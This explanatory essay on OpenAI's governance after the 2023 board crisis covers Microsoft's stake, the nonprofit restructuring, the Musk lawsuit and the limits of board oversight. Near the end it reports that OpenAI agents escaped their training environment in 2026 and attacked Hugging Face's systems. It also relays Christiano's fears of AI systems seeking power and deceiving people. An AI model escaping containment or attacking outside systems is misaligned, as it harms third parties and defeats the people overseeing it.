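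Other charges concern OpenAI's product safety checks. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman had also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the committee's approval. In The New Yorker's version, McCauley heard about the India release from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting, after Altman had briefed the directors for many hours.

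The directors needed to know whether the committee had approved GPT-4, even if they didn't think the model was dangerous or want it delayed. They had no other routine way to judge whether commercialization was moving faster than caution allowed. A false report could cause harm even if the model turned out to be harmless, because the directors would have been just as badly informed about a dangerous one.

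David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this argument at the trial. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He was a paid witness for Musk, and his opinion about assumed facts is not evidence that the events took place. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, but he did not need that knowledge to say what directors should expect from a chief executive.

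The dispute over Toner's paper also involved trust and safety. Her criticism was about safety practices, but the directors objected mainly to what Altman allegedly told them about one another. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. On that account, safety was one of several reasons to want an honest chief executive.

The Post reporters' image of an emergency brake therefore leaves out an earlier step. By their own account, the directors fired Altman because they could no longer rely on him to tell them whether OpenAI was moving too fast, not because it was. Their concern about AI probably made them less willing to tolerate this than an ordinary board. The new directors, after all, had WilmerHale's findings on the same conduct and kept Altman on, although by then they also knew how much damage firing him had nearly done to the company.

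## What became of nonprofit control and Microsoft's advantage

Altman never went to work for Microsoft, so the outcome Oremus, Mark and Tan had treated as most likely fell through within two days. Two of their commentators' forecasts also proved wrong. Havemeyer had imagined OpenAI shrinking into a research organization, but the staff stayed and the company grew, its valuation rising from about $86 billion at the time of the crisis to about $500 billion by October 2025. Raji had expected both companies to spend at least six months rebuilding their teams, but neither had to because Altman returned after five days.

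The claims in the headline, that Microsoft was in the driver's seat and that the idea of OpenAI was dead, took longer to test.

### Microsoft's influence and its stake

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying the new directors had made enough progress that it no longer needed the seat. By then, British and American regulators were examining Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

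Microsoft's largest gains came with the restructuring of October 2025. Until then, its rights to OpenAI's technology had stopped at AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration, which could have ended or changed its rights. The nonprofit therefore had some leverage over OpenAI's biggest investor, which the Post analysis did not mention. The new agreement removed most of that leverage. An independent panel of experts must now verify any claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

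Microsoft also received 27 per cent of the new company, worth about $135 billion, in ordinary shares without the old limit on profits. In return it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that this was a "major concession". But he said Microsoft had been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand anyway and had gained long-term access to the technology, which was more valuable.

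OpenAI soon used its new freedom. In February 2026 Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI was to add $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's computing services. In April OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, reportedly told staff in a memo that the original Microsoft terms had limited the company's ability to reach business customers.

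Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again that month. According to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030. These payments do not depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would not stop them.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had hardly changed. It still held about 27 per cent on 31 March 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to a bubbles.town summary of its quarterly filing. OpenAI has also become one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

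The Post's reporters were therefore right that Microsoft would do very well out of OpenAI. Struck's claim that Microsoft had acquired all of OpenAI's value was wrong, since it ended up with about a quarter of the company. "In the driver's seat" also suggests that Microsoft controlled OpenAI's direction, but the evidence for that is weaker. A company with that control would probably not have let OpenAI commit $138 billion to Amazon.

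### The antitrust inquiries

Struck had also predicted that Altman's firing would rule out any antitrust issue. Less than three weeks later, in December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on whether the partnership amounted to a merger, citing recent changes in OpenAI's governance, some of which had involved Microsoft.

The CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate the partnership under merger law. It found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, the change British merger law required for an investigation. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

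In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies to hand over information about their AI partnerships. A year later, its staff warned in a report that such deals could make it hard for AI developers to change cloud providers. The report was a market study and contained no accusation that Microsoft or OpenAI had broken the law.

Struck was wrong to think regulators would take no interest, although neither inquiry forced the companies to change their partnership. The British finding is also relevant to the headline, because the CMA concluded, after reviewing the evidence for more than a year, that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it.

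### The plan to end nonprofit control

The nonprofit's future was in more doubt after Altman's return than during the crisis. His firing and reinstatement set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of a plan to turn OpenAI into a public benefit corporation.

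OpenAI published the plan that December. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. If OpenAI had carried out this plan, the Post's headline would have been close to literally true.

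On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Both had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. The nonprofit form had not given the directors enough power to make Altman's dismissal last, but eighteen months later it gave the two attorneys general standing to resist a plan proposed by OpenAI's own leaders.

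The attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to oppose a revised restructuring, in exchange for commitments. The capped-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In return it gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. It is hard to tell whether this was a good exchange because OpenAI had not disclosed the caps then in force or the full terms of the extra shares, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) complained. The group, which includes legal campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, also feared that the promise of extra shares would tempt the Foundation to favour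 speed when caution would serve the public better.

### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. It holds these rights through a special class of shares, under the terms of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or most of its assets, or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board can give up the special shares, which would end its control.

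Other shareholders also have some power over the directors. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If votes followed those stakes, shareholders could have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes only if Microsoft and holders of more than four-fifths of the remaining shares agreed. Microsoft, which had no vote on OpenAI's directors in 2023, can now vote to remove them.

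In another respect, the Foundation is weaker than the board that fired Altman. That board oversaw the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive directly. The chief executive now answers to the board of OpenAI Group. If the Group board wanted to keep him, the Foundation would have to replace that board's directors before it could remove him. Not For Private Gain called the change "a significant downgrade", but described the outcome as much better than the December 2024 plan.

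The mission also takes priority in fewer decisions than it did under the old structure, where it always came before profit. The directors of OpenAI Group must now consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but may weigh it against shareholders' interests on other matters. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the stricter rule did not extend to areas such as lobbying, where the mission and those interests might also conflict.

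The Foundation's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand additional safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is a more direct way to stop a release than anything the directors had in 2023, when they used their power to dismiss Altman.

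Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had. But OpenAI could no longer reduce them quietly, because it must notify California's attorney general before any material change. The full extent of the powers is less clear, because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment.

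Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee can overrule that decision, but to do so it has to know that something is wrong. The directors who fired Altman said they could not rely on what he told them about safety. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and must receive the safety information that its directors get, so if managers gave those directors an inaccurate account, he would receive it too.

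### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who had donated about $44 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, first sued in February 2024. He argued that the company had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations, and later asked the court to block its conversion to a for-profit company. By April 2026 he was also asking the court to remove Altman from the board and to award any damages to OpenAI's charity.

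On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had missed the deadline for suing under the statute of limitations. The jury therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises to its donors. The restructured company survived the challenge without a ruling that its conduct had been proper, which left the attorneys general best placed to enforce its mission.

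### Christiano joins the board

The settlement required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he had since advised the US government on testing advanced models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the Foundation's oversight.

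Christiano gave more alarming reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026). His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. His main fear was that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly, while companies were still training them in ways that could lead them to seek power or deceive people. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

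As Roose had predicted in 2023, an advocate of caution now had to share power with business leaders. Two months before Christiano's appointment, OpenAI had added two banking and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Altman, who returned in 2023 without a board seat, now sits on both. Of the four directors who fired him, only D'Angelo remains.

### Control on paper

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the settlement came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him as saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman was an obvious attempt to do so, even if the directors' main complaint was about his honesty. But the attempt failed, and almost the same people now run the nonprofit and the company.

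Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published on the settlement's first anniversary. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if those directors would have to replace themselves. In November 2025, every member of the safety committee except Kolter sat on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thought the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

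Christiano's appointment did not reduce the number of shared directors. California's memorandum had said that one "current" director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this meant that an existing director would leave the company's board. The Foundation appointed a new director instead. This satisfied Delaware's wording, and the campaigners accepted that it met the minimum requirement.

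They also questioned whether the directors were independent of Altman and of one another. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. The settlement requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that board decide which ones are.

The safety incidents of 2026 raised doubts about the committee. That summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The campaigners linked this to a lack of resources, arguing that a few part-time directors could not supervise so large a company. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the company's staff and technology free of charge but,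 contrary to the campaigners' claim, does not require it to staff the committee properly.

The incident also shows a limit of the power to halt releases. The agents escaped during training, so blocking a release would not have stopped them. The committee would have had to find fault with OpenAI's training practices beforehand. Its mandate allows this, but it takes much more knowledge and time. According to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined. The public therefore had little way to judge what the committee had done about them.

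### Control with regulators behind it

The argument that nonprofit control is real depends mostly on the attorneys general. They had already shown they could change OpenAI's plans, and the settlement gives them more means of oversight. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its right to appoint directors. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

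If the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle take action against the directors for breaching their legal duty to the charity's mission. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, thought the new arrangement might lead to more supervision in practice than OpenAI had faced before 2025, when officials had similar powers but no regular meetings. Bonta's office has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

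An attorney general who is notified of a change cannot veto it, and one who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Both officials also accepted the end of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's special authority over AGI, two of the features that had most clearly set OpenAI apart from an ordinary company. They can hold the directors to their duties, but they cannot give them the judgment or the will to halt a model that looks dangerous and would make a great deal of money.

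The evidence so far supports the regulators' view that the control exists and the critics' view that no one is likely to use it against the company's wishes. A director who tried would be in a stronger position than Toner or McCauley were in 2023, with a written power to halt a release and a duty to ignore shareholders' interests when deciding whether to use it. But employees still own part of the company, which is worth far more than it was when they threatened to leave. They could still leave even if an attorney general defended the directors' decision in court.
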